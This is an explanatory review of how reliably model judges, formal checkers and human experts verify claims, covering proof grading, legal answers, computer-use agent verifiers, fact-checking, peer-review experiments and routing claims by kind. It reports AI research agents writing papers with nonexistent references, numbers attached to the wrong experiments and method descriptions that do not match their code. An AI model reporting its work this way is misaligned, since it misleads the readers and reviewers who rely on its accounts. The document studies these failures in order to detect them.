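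The two Olympiad studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Pass/fail grading only requires detecting a serious error, while grading on the 0–7 scale also requires deciding how much the error matters. Ospanov and colleagues' solutions are probably also harder to grade, because they are correct solutions with deliberately inserted faults. The difference between the tasks also appears in Grayzel's own results, where the expensive judges ranked solutions more like the human graders did but were no better at pass/fail.

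Grayzel also combined GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a third cheap model, Gemma-4-31B. The table converts the published rates for all 1,000 benchmark solutions into counts. Human graders passed 341 and failed 659.

| Judge or rule | Accepted, of 341 that humans passed | Accepted, of 659 that humans failed | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 325 | 183 | 80.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 303 | 120 | 84.2% |
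| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 277 | 63 | 87.3% |
| Majority of the three | 311 | 107 | 86.3% |
| All three must accept | 265 | 45 | 87.9% |

Requiring a unanimous verdict instead of a majority cuts the false acceptance rate from 16% to 7% but raises the false rejection rate from 9% to 22%. Overall agreement hardly changes, so the choice depends on which error does more harm. Unanimity is better if accepted proofs go straight into a database, and a majority is better if an expert will read them first. Even under unanimity, human graders failed about one in seven of the accepted solutions.

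Adding judges did not clearly improve the verdicts, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone did about as well as either vote. It also accounts for much of the unanimous rule's strictness. Grayzel had predicted that the unanimous rule would do best on 600 solutions set aside for a final check. It tied with the other combinations there, although it again let through fewer bad solutions than the majority vote. Different models can also make the same mistakes, which limits how much any vote can help.

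### Judging without a reference

A new theorem has no reference solution, and Grayzel makes no claim about judging without one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested judging without a reference solution and found that small open models missed more errors than frontier models but did not wrongly reject more good proofs. Grayzel puts the overall gap in accuracy at about 10%, and suggests that a reference solution closes it by leaving the judge less to work out.

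*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, without giving them a reference, on 888 AI-written proofs that experts had checked in full. The proofs range from undergraduate to doctoral qualifying-exam level.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% |
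| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% |

GPT-OSS-120B accepted 18% of failed solutions in Grayzel's full benchmark, where it had a reference, and 61% of invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' study, where it had none. The missing reference is probably not the only reason for the difference, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts had varied, which left few easy cases. Still, a user who chose a cheap judge for new mathematics because of the earlier result would accept most of the invalid proofs in a set like this one. Claude Opus 4.8, a more expensive model, did about as badly. Stronger models released since the study appeared in July 2026 may do better.

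GPT-5.5 caught the most invalid proofs but also rejected 95 valid ones in the analysed run. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, for example treating a conventional omission or an equivalent formulation as a serious error. These are disagreements about how much detail a proof needs, which the prompt could at least partly settle.

A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong explanation. Kong and colleagues compared the judges' explanations with the experts' notes. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if it also identified what was wrong. The difference may not matter for a filter that discards proofs, but it matters a lot to an author who has to repair the proof or a referee who starts from the judge's explanation.

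The same team trained a smaller model on about 2,000 expert annotations and had it check each proof eight times, accepting the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 proofs not seen in training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and 15.0% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the valid ones and 20.0% of the invalid ones. Requiring eight acceptances instead of one cut the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23.0% to 15.0%, and the share of valid ones by only two percentage points. Some runs evidently caught errors that others missed, unlike the nearly identical runs in Ospanov and colleagues' study.

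Shortening the chain of reasoning can help too. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports tests on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. When asked to judge whole proofs, GPT-5.4 missed the flawed statements and objected to valid proofs on pedantic grounds. An agent that verified the proofs step by step found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. Feeding the proof to a model one sentence at a time did not work, so the benefit depends on how the system checks each step. In one of the three wrong rejections, the agent applied a definition as written, while the human expert had silently assumed a stronger condition that usually holds in practice.

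### Law: human-written and AI-written answers

Even with a reference solution and a detailed marking scheme, a model judge of legal reasoning can face a question on which experts disagree. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) studied exam-style answers in German law, where the writer has to find the governing rule, define its elements, apply each one to the facts and reach a conclusion. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, received the task, an expert's reference solution and the answer, and scored ten aspects of the answer for a total out of 100.

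Three blind reviewers and the expert who wrote the task graded each of 45 answers. The highest and lowest of the three blind scores were 24 points apart on average. The model judge differed from the reviewers' mean by about 11 points on average, with almost no tendency to be too generous or too harsh. Its pass/fail verdicts agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.60. The judge is well within the range of human disagreement, though that range is wide.

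To test whether a judge could replace a reviewer, the team counted how many of the five blind reviewers the judge matched or beat. To pass, it needed at least half. On human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched or beat three, and four other judges failed. When the team used the task author's grade as the reference, GPT-5.4-mini again matched or beat three reviewers on human-written answers, but none on AI-written answers.

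All six judges did worse on the AI-written answers. The judges came from several companies and included open-weight models, so a preference for text from their own model family is unlikely to explain this. The disagreements were concentrated on answers that reached their result by a different method from the reference solution. AI-written answers may use such methods more often, though the study didn't test this directly.

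With only five reviewers, each accounts for 0.20 of the score, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The pass on human-written answers is therefore weak evidence that the judge can replace a human reviewer. The evidence for the drop on AI-written answers is somewhat stronger because all six judges showed it, but they all graded the same small set. Anyone using a judge on AI output should at least test it on AI output, since good results on human work may not carry over.

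### Checking what a computer-use agent did

A computer-use agent operates a web browser or other software on a person's behalf. It leaves a record of its actions and a series of screenshots, which a verifier uses to judge whether the agent completed the task. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared their own judge, the Universal Verifier, with two older ones, using human labels for 140 task records from an in-house set and 106 from an outside one. A false acceptance here is a failed task that the verifier counts as a success.

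| Verifier and model | False acceptance, in-house / outside set | False rejection, in-house / outside set |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

With a newer model, the older verifiers accepted fewer failed tasks but rejected many more successful ones, so most of the Universal Verifier's advantage must come from its design. It first writes success criteria from the task alone, so it can't adjust them to fit the agent's behaviour. For each criterion, it then picks out the most relevant screenshots and checks them for evidence.

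Better criteria accounted for roughly half of the improvement in kappa during development. Early versions included requirements the user had never stated. They also penalised a single mistake several times, because one early error made the agent fail every criterion that depended on it.

The 8% on the outside set is a better guide to performance than the 1% on the in-house set, because the team used the in-house set during development. The verifier also rejects nearly a third of successful tasks. That may be acceptable when choosing an agent's training examples, where a false success does more harm than a lost example, but an agent's success rate measured this way would be far too low.

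The verifier's kappa of 0.58 on the outside set is about the same as the kappa between two human annotators (0.53 to 0.57). Some of the remaining disagreement was due to human error. When the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after the verifier had pointed out a problem they had missed. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, so 16.6% is an upper estimate of their mistakes.

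### What makes a claim suitable, and a test on fact-checking

Model judges do best when they have a reference or source to compare with, a short chain of reasoning to follow and an explicit criterion. Users partly control these conditions, since they can find the source, break up a long argument or write down what counts as success before asking for a verdict.

Fact-checking against a source should meet all of these conditions, because the source is available, one comparison often settles the matter, and the criterion is whether the source supports the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this task on numbers in papers written by AI research agents. The agents had left their result files, so human annotators could check whether each number came from the experiment described in the agent's paper.

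Of 211 numbers, the annotators traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source in the files. Claude Opus 5.5 received the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries from the files. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the other 53 (36%). Its kappa with the human labels on whether a number was traceable was 0.64. Two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.96 on a subset of 48 numbers.

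In all 19 false acceptances, the number had a source but the paper attached it to the wrong result. In one paper, the reported error of a new method was a standard deviation from a different run. The judge accepted none of the six numbers that had no source. Even with the right files in the prompt, a judge can be good at confirming that a number exists and much worse at confirming that it means what the paper says.

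Model judges show a similar weakness when they check ordinary sentences. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) used 29,320 claims paired with source documents. Two commercial models, each working alone, accepted about 89% of the supported claims and about 33% of the unsupported ones. The best systems, including the one from Hobbs and Hinson's company, average about 79.5% accuracy when supported and unsupported claims count equally.

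An explicit criterion doesn't make different judges equally strict. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two automatic checkers examined the same 2,000 claims from an AI search tool. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.42 on evidence the tool had quoted and 0.09, close to chance, on evidence it had retrieved but not shown.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same problem in judgments of whole papers. Two judges, one using GPT-6-Astra and the other Claude Opus 5.5, applied the same criteria to 30 papers to decide whether each accurately described the agent's work. Each judge was highly consistent when it regraded the same paper, and both ranked the three groups of AI developers in the same order. But the GPT-6-Astra judge passed 6 papers and the Claude Opus 5.5 judge passed 12, with only 5 in common. A user could use either judge to help compare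 developers on this sample, but the pass rates differ too much to establish how many of the papers are accurate.

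## What a human expert's verdict establishes

Human experts can be wrong, but tests of model judges usually count the human verdict as the right answer, and so do cascades that end with an expert. In 2026, for a test of AI in theoretical physics, Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague asked other physicists for unpublished results that would each take a leading researcher about a day to work out. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that by the time the set was complete, the AI model GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of the problems. According to *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), from the Chinese science outlet 果壳, the organisers then gave Astra the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra instead found subtle errors in several of the human solutions, and after rechecking them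 the organisers raised its score to 49 out of 50. Roughly one reference answer in ten had apparently been wrong, although the contributors were experts answering their own questions.

Experts can miss factual errors. They also disagree about matters of judgement, such as whether a result is important, and it may be impossible to say which of them is right. Experiments on peer review have measured both problems in experts who worked without automated advice.

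### Two committees, one set of papers

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice had two separate groups of reviewers assess the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 experiment, which programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers at random into two groups. They divided the senior reviewers, called area chairs, by hand so that both groups covered the same fields. Each paper went through the whole process twice, with a separate author reply each time.

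Both committees reached a decision on 166 papers:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 74% of the papers, but most of the agreement was on rejections. The second committee rejected half of the 44 papers that the first accepted. Two committees accepting papers at random at these rates would have agreed 61% of the time, so kappa is only 0.33. Every pair of human proof graders in *GTBench* had a higher kappa.

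Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. Seven years later, they found no correlation between scores and citation counts among accepted papers, though they did find one among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. The result was nearly the same as in the first experiment, although the field had grown enormously since then. Their analysis suggests that accepting fewer papers would make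 the outcome more arbitrary, which fits the finding that reviewers have most trouble telling good papers apart.

An acceptance decision depends on correctness, novelty, importance and clarity together, so these figures don't give an error rate for any one of them. Two committees might agree that a theorem is true but disagree about its importance. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the theorem is true. Fukui cites the philosopher Benedikt Löwe's work on referees for this point.

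For a claim such as "this scheduling result is an important advance", one expert's approval is weak evidence that another would approve. Asking several experts gives a better estimate of what the field thinks. A wide spread of answers is also worth reporting, and a cascade that records only a single yes or no loses it.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

Measuring how often experts miss factual errors requires knowing where the errors are, so medical journals have planted them.

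In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* had accepted, added eight errors and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They received 221 reports. The reviewers found two of the errors on average, and 16% found none. *The Peer Review Process* notes that nobody found more than five. In the same experiment, neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports affected how many errors they found.

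Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger version in 2008. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers took part, and the researchers altered three published reports of randomised trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance). They added nine major and five minor errors to each report. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. They found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 major errors, depending on the paper. Training some of the reviewers between papers made only a slight difference.

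On average, a reviewer catches 2.6 of the nine major errors, or about 29%. Three reviewers who missed errors independently would together catch about 64%. Real panels probably catch fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

These detection rates for single errors don't translate directly into false acceptance rates for whole papers, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other eight. Still, reviewers who recommended rejection did find more errors than those who didn't. The error they caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which more than 60% of them noticed on each paper, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers. Favourable reports thus came disproportionately from reviewers who had missed errors, which is a problem for a cascade that treats an expert's acceptance as final.

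The planted errors may have been harder or easier to spot than natural ones, but reviewers do badly on natural errors too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Part of the trouble is that reviewers seldom see the data or the analysis code and wouldn't have time to check them if they did, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out. The instructions matter too. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with some training and an online checklist detected inadequate reporting better than the journals' usual process did. An expert given a specific question and the material needed to answer it is therefore doing a different kind of check from one given a whole manuscript and a deadline.

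Mathematics seems to have no planted-error experiment on this scale, but its history supports the same conclusion. Fukui recounts that the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. Voevodsky blamed the habit of not checking a trusted author's hardest arguments in detail, and spent his last years working on foundations for machine-checked mathematics. Referees can do much better than the medical averages, however. In 1993, questions from one referee, Nick Katz, exposed the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But that result was exceptionally important, and leading experts were reviewing it.

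### When errors are rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), which reports an experiment where volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

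When targets are rare, searchers give up sooner, because they found nothing in nearly every previous search, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Requiring stronger evidence also reduces false alarms, so this change isn't simply carelessness.

Later findings differ on how general the effect is. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that it largely disappeared when people could correct their last response, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. Also in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that the effect persisted in simulated baggage screening. David Gur and colleagues (2003) had varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on radiologists' performance. However, they measured how well readers separated abnormal images from normal ones across all possible cut-offs, and that score would not change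 if a reader merely became more reluctant to report an abnormality.

The most relevant evidence about experts comes from breast cancer screening. In *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

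An expert at the end of a cascade is often in the same position as those radiologists at work. Suppose again that half of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that each earlier verifier accepts 10% of the wrong claims and 95% of the right ones it receives. The table applies the 2005 miss rates to an expert who sees only claims that every earlier verifier accepted.

| Claims the expert sees | Wrong claims among them | Missed if the miss rate stays at 7% | Missed with the prevalence effect |
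|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 35 | 35 |
| 525 accepted by one verifier | 50 (9.5%) | 3.5 | 8 |
| About 456 accepted by two verifiers | 5 (1.1%) | 0.35 | 1.5 |

The earlier verifiers still help a great deal, cutting the expert's misses from 35 to 1.5. But they help about four times less than someone would calculate from an expert's miss rate on an even mix of right and wrong claims. An evaluation might well have measured the miss rate on such a mix, because a balanced test set gives the most information for the least expert time.

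The calculation is only an illustration. Refereeing a proof for three days is a different task from scanning an image for a few seconds, so the effect could be much smaller or take another form. It also depends on how claims reach the expert. If earlier tiers settle the easy claims and escalate only those they can't decide, the expert may see a high proportion of wrong claims, in which case errors wouldn't be rare.

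When wrong claims are rare, one way to help the expert catch them is to mix known wrong claims into the queue. Airport screening systems similarly add images of fictitious weapons to scans of passengers' bags. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer targets after short bursts in which targets were frequent and they received feedback. Planted claims also give a running estimate of the expert's miss rate, but the expert has to spend some time on claims that nobody needed to check.

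### The Yang–Mills committee

Experts can contribute even when a computer has established that a proof is valid. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for half a century without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI produced an AI-written proof, with a Lean version, and brought the work to a committee of five: David Gross (chair), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem.

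Douglas and colleagues reported on 3 November 2026 that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal version matched the informal one. They had finished by 25 November. They wrote in the fourth statement of *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question for such a problem is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

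The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem in this subject could be too weak if it merely asserted the existence of some four-dimensional theory obeying the general axioms of quantum field theory. That would be true of a theory in which particles never interact, and mathematicians have had examples of those for decades. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The proof was therefore better than the evidence first offered for it, but finding that out took people who knew what distinguishes Yang–Mills theory from similar theories.

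The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis needed the same kind of scrutiny, but received it before there was a proof to check. Fukui describes how an early Lean version depended on the value Lean assigns to the zeta function at the one point where the function has no proper value. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

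The committee's statement says little about what the Yang–Mills result means, but the committee argues for releasing such material with an account of what it "does and does not establish". The prize problem also asks for a proof of the mass gap, meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, and the existence of the theory doesn't imply this. So even though every line of the Lean code was right, a reader would be wrong to take "Yang–Mills proved" to mean that the whole problem was solved.

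The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean could not have detected this, because a Lean file records which theorems a proof uses but not whose ideas they were. A model with search tools might have caught some of the omissions. But how much a construction owes to earlier work is a matter of judgement, and another five experts might have reached a different conclusion.

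This work took five senior people more than three weeks, and they withheld the proof from everyone else during that time. After much controversy, they released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it, and they couldn't promise to review every other submission they received. Nobody has independently measured how often such a committee is wrong. Its verdict on the definitions is credible because its members know the field and explained their findings, and other physicists can now examine the released files.

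### Whether the expert should have the last word

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues for human judgement in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority. Mathematicians come to know a theorem by trying to refute it. Anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon becomes convinced that it can't happen, and understands why. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but its certificate doesn't give the reader the conviction that comes from attempting a refutation.

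This is persuasive as an account of understanding, but it doesn't show that an expert's verdict is more reliable. It applies just as well to expert verdicts, because someone who accepts a theorem on a referee's approval is also relying on authority. The referee's work is also harder to repeat than a run of the kernel.

A stronger argument for giving experts the final say is that somebody has to decide what a claim means before any checker can test it, and researchers assess model judges against human labels too. On this view, experts must be the last tier however often they err, because humans set the standard that the other verifiers have to meet.

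People decide what counts as a proof, but that doesn't make them the best at checking one. Fukui gives the example of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, a panel of referees said it was only "99% certain" and couldn't check all the computations. The formal proof that Hales and his collaborators completed in 2014 removed the remaining doubt. For that claim, escalation meant going from the referees to a formal checker, and asking the referees to confirm its result would have made little sense.

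Models can also find errors that experts would struggle to find. Nie and colleagues ran their verifier on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The experiment used no formal checker. It doesn't show how many other mistakes the verifier missed or what the experts would have found unaided, and a flaw in a written proof doesn't make its theorem false. But it does separate two tasks that the phrase "final authority" combines: finding an error in a long paper, and the much easier task of confirming an error that somebody has already pointed out.

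Institutions have mostly left the final verdict to humans. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui argues that these rules date from a time when nobody could check correctness directly, and that a prize committee could now agree on the formal statement in advance and have a kernel check the proof. That would work for a problem as well specified as the Riemann Hypothesis. In the Yang–Mills case, the committee had to strengthen the test after seeing the proof, so fixing the statement too early might have led it to reward the wrong theorem.

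An expert can still overrule a formal checker, but a referee who doubts a theorem that several kernels have accepted must show that the proof fails on one of Buzzard's four questions. A feeling that the result is implausible is a good reason to look for such a failure, but if a thorough search finds none, the referee is more likely to be wrong than the checker.

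## Matching kinds of claims to verifiers

The basic routing rule is to send each claim to the verifier that uses the fewest resources among those reliable for that kind of claim. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a version of this rule for monitoring coding agents. Fixed rules catch exact violations, a model judge handles cases that depend on context, and people make the final decision. Jarmak acknowledges that this ordering is a convention from one practitioner's account and that nobody has measured it independently.

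The rule works well when both verifiers are formal. *LLM2Cert* (2026) reports on 81 AI-written mathematical certificates containing 296 separate conditions. An SMT solver, a program that automatically determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold, settled 270 of them within 30 seconds each, and the rest went to Lean. Together the two tools verified 80 certificates, compared with 59 for the solver alone and 64 for Lean alone. The average time per verified certificate was about 94 seconds, compared with 579 for Lean alone. The combined figures come from joining separate records of the two tools, not from a single run. Neither tool should accept a false condition, so trying the faster one first can waste only a little time. When the first verifier can wrongly accept a claim, applying the rule also requires evidence of how often it does.

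There is good reason to check claims by kind instead of giving a whole document one verdict. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five AI research systems. They reran code to check the main scores, looked up every reference, and had model judges compare the described methods with the code. For the system DeepScientist, scores reproduced in 11 of 12 papers, but 42 of 201 references did not exist and only 5 of 15 papers described the method their code used. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 had no invented references, but its scores reproduced in only 5 of 12 papers. A reader who checked only one kind of claim would have misjudged either system. The team's own system, ScientistOne, did best overall, though the team designed it around the same standard as the audit.

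The rule makes three assumptions, each of which sometimes fails: an output can be split into claims, a claim's kind can be recognised before anyone checks it, and a verifier is about equally reliable on all claims of one kind.

### Splitting an output into claims

Taking a claim out of context can change its meaning. "If all jobs have the same length, the algorithm finds the shortest schedule" may be true, but a careless split drops the condition and leaves "the algorithm finds the shortest schedule", which may be false.

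In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested claim splitting by dividing 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. A language model used news articles to decide whether each rumour was true. They scored its answers with macro-F1, which gives true and false rumours equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
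|---|---|
| Whole rumour and all the articles | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, and all the articles repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, and only the sentences relevant to each | 0.627 |

The first improvement could be chance. The second is too large for that, but it depended on people judging every sub-claim and picking out the relevant sentences. When the model's verdicts replaced the human ones, the score was 0.60 with the relevant sentences and 0.43 with the repeated articles. On another dataset, which had neither human verdicts nor matched sentences, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. Splitting therefore seems worthwhile only if somebody also finds the evidence for each part.

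Akhter and colleagues also argue that a verifier does less harm by marking a doubtful sub-claim "unverified" than by guessing. The more cautious of their two models was clearly worse at judging sub-claims, yet its verdicts led to almost the same final score. This result fits their argument, but the scores varied a lot between runs.

Leaving a compound claim whole is also risky, because a verifier may accept it on evidence for only one part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a system that did this with statements it had failed to split. As a compromise, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes looking for evidence part by part but scoring that evidence against the full claim.

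Some errors lie in how an agent's steps fit together. Afoud and Wu describe an agent that had to name the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. In the first step, the agent correctly found Esparza's birthplace, Guadalajara in Mexico. In the second, it looked for a navigator and returned the wrong man. In the third, it looked for who had explored the east coast of "the region" found in the second step, although that step had returned a person, and it answered James Cook. Each step passed its own check because its answer was of the right type and occurred in the retrieved text. A program could have detected that the second step returned a person where the third needed a region, but the pilot had no such check.

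### Recognising the kind of a claim

A router has to tell numbers from citations before it can send them to different checks. This sorting is itself a verification step, and it can go wrong. ScientistOne's claim verifier extracted 639 numerical claims from 15 papers and compared each with the experiment log. Twelve failed, but at most four were real mismatches. Most of the others weren't experimental results. One was the "80GB" in a description of a graphics processor, and another was the subscript *k* − 1, which the program had read as the number −1.

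These mistakes were easy to find because each one raised an alarm, whereas nothing flags a claim that the sorter overlooks. Meng and colleagues found that an automated reviewer rejected some of ScientistOne's papers for exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which their claim verifier did not fully cover.

A single claim can also belong to two kinds. *PaperDoctor* (2026), which describes a system for checking draft papers, gives the example of a sentence that reports 92.3% accuracy on an image benchmark, 3.1 points above the previous best. An experiment log can confirm the accuracy, but the margin also depends on other people's papers. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of statements from peer reviews, the largest source of error was statements that mixed an observation with the reviewer's interpretation of it.

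Requiring the AI model to declare the kind of each claim makes some sorting errors visible. *VERITYGATE* (2026) does this for AI-written text about credit cards and rejects any claim that doesn't cite the type of evidence its declared kind requires. In a small test, 138 of 139 rejected claims cited something, but not the required type of evidence. The rule doesn't show whether the citation or the declared kind was wrong.

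When a claim is ambiguous, it is safest to check each reading. Eigner and colleagues did this for the claim that the maximum of *x*e⁻ˣ for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so they used Lean to refute the reading on which 0.37 is exact and prove the one on which it is rounded. The claim's author must then say which reading was meant. Eigner and colleagues' system also fixes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can replace a hard claim with an easier one after seeing a result.

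### Differences within a kind

Even correctly sorted claims of the same kind can differ greatly in difficulty. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a blind expert review of 100 claims that an AI verifier had accepted as faithful to heart-disease guidelines. The experts found errors in 2 of 89 claims chosen at random (2.2%) and in 3 of 11 that a second model judge had disputed (27.3%). With so few disputed claims, their true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 57%, but even 10% is well above 2.2%. The errors were small, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute where the guideline says 170.

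Disagreement between judges reveals this difference, which an average error rate for "claims supported by a guideline" would hide. It therefore makes sense to use an expert's time on the disputed claims.

Another response is to define narrower kinds of claims. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) compares ways of checking final answers to mathematics problems. Fixed rules were most accurate on plain numbers and fractions but didn't apply to most answers, while a small trained model was most accurate on square roots and other symbolic expressions. The paper's router uses whichever verifier did best in each category. The router's accuracy is probably overstated, since the same labelled answers were used to choose the verifiers and to test the choice. Narrower kinds also have fewer test cases each and give the sorter more chances to be wrong.

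### A table of claim kinds

The table lists a suggested first verifier for each kind of claim. The last column gives the question that remains open after that verifier accepts the claim.

| Kind of claim | First verifier | Characteristic failure | Left for a later tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal derivation | Solver or proof checker | Accepts a valid proof of a different statement | Is the formal statement the intended one? |
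| Program behaviour | Tests, or a proof against a specification | Misses whatever the tests or specification leave out | Do they cover what users need? |
| Match between formal and intended statement | Mechanical tests, then a model judge | Overlooks a missing or extra condition | What did the author mean? |
| Arithmetic | Program that redoes the calculation | Computes correctly from the wrong inputs | Are the inputs and the formula right? |
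| Support by a cited source | Database lookup, then a model judge with the passage | Accepts a claim broader than the source | Is the source itself right? |
| Empirical generalisation | Rerun of the analysis or experiment | Confirms the result only for the data or setting used | Does it hold elsewhere? |
| Quality or importance | Several experts | Depends on which experts one asks | How far do opinions differ, and who decides? |
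| Ethical or legal judgement | Expert, with a formal checker for any exact rules | Treats a contested reading as settled | Who takes responsibility for the decision? |

To test whether a formal statement matches the intended one, *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines several lightweight checks. One model judge compares the Lean statement directly with the original. Another compares the original with a separate agent's English translation of the Lean statement. A numerical check and a vacuity check, which looks for statements that hold only because they are empty, can each block the result. The paper treats the translation back into English as a guarantee that the meaning has been preserved, while Eigner and colleagues more cautiously call it only a signal. *Magenta* (2026) calls a Lean proof a "soft certificate" if only a model judge has compared its statement with the question.

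A paper's numbers can also pass a check without being reproducible. The system in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) keeps a list of every value its experiments produced, and rejects a paper if a number in the abstract or results isn't on the list. Meng and colleagues audited the system and could reproduce its scores in only 5 of 12 papers. Some programs crashed because helper files were missing, one scoring program differed from the official version, and some scores varied randomly from run to run. Checking numbers against a list of recorded values can catch invented or miscopied ones, but it can't detect any of these faults.

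Citations most often fail because the claim overstates the source. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a test in which every quantitative claim in a draft needed an exact quotation from a source. Five of the 15 claims failed, one because the source contradicted it and four because they were broader than the evidence. The test covered only one draft, but a careful author had written it after reading the sources and with no deadline.

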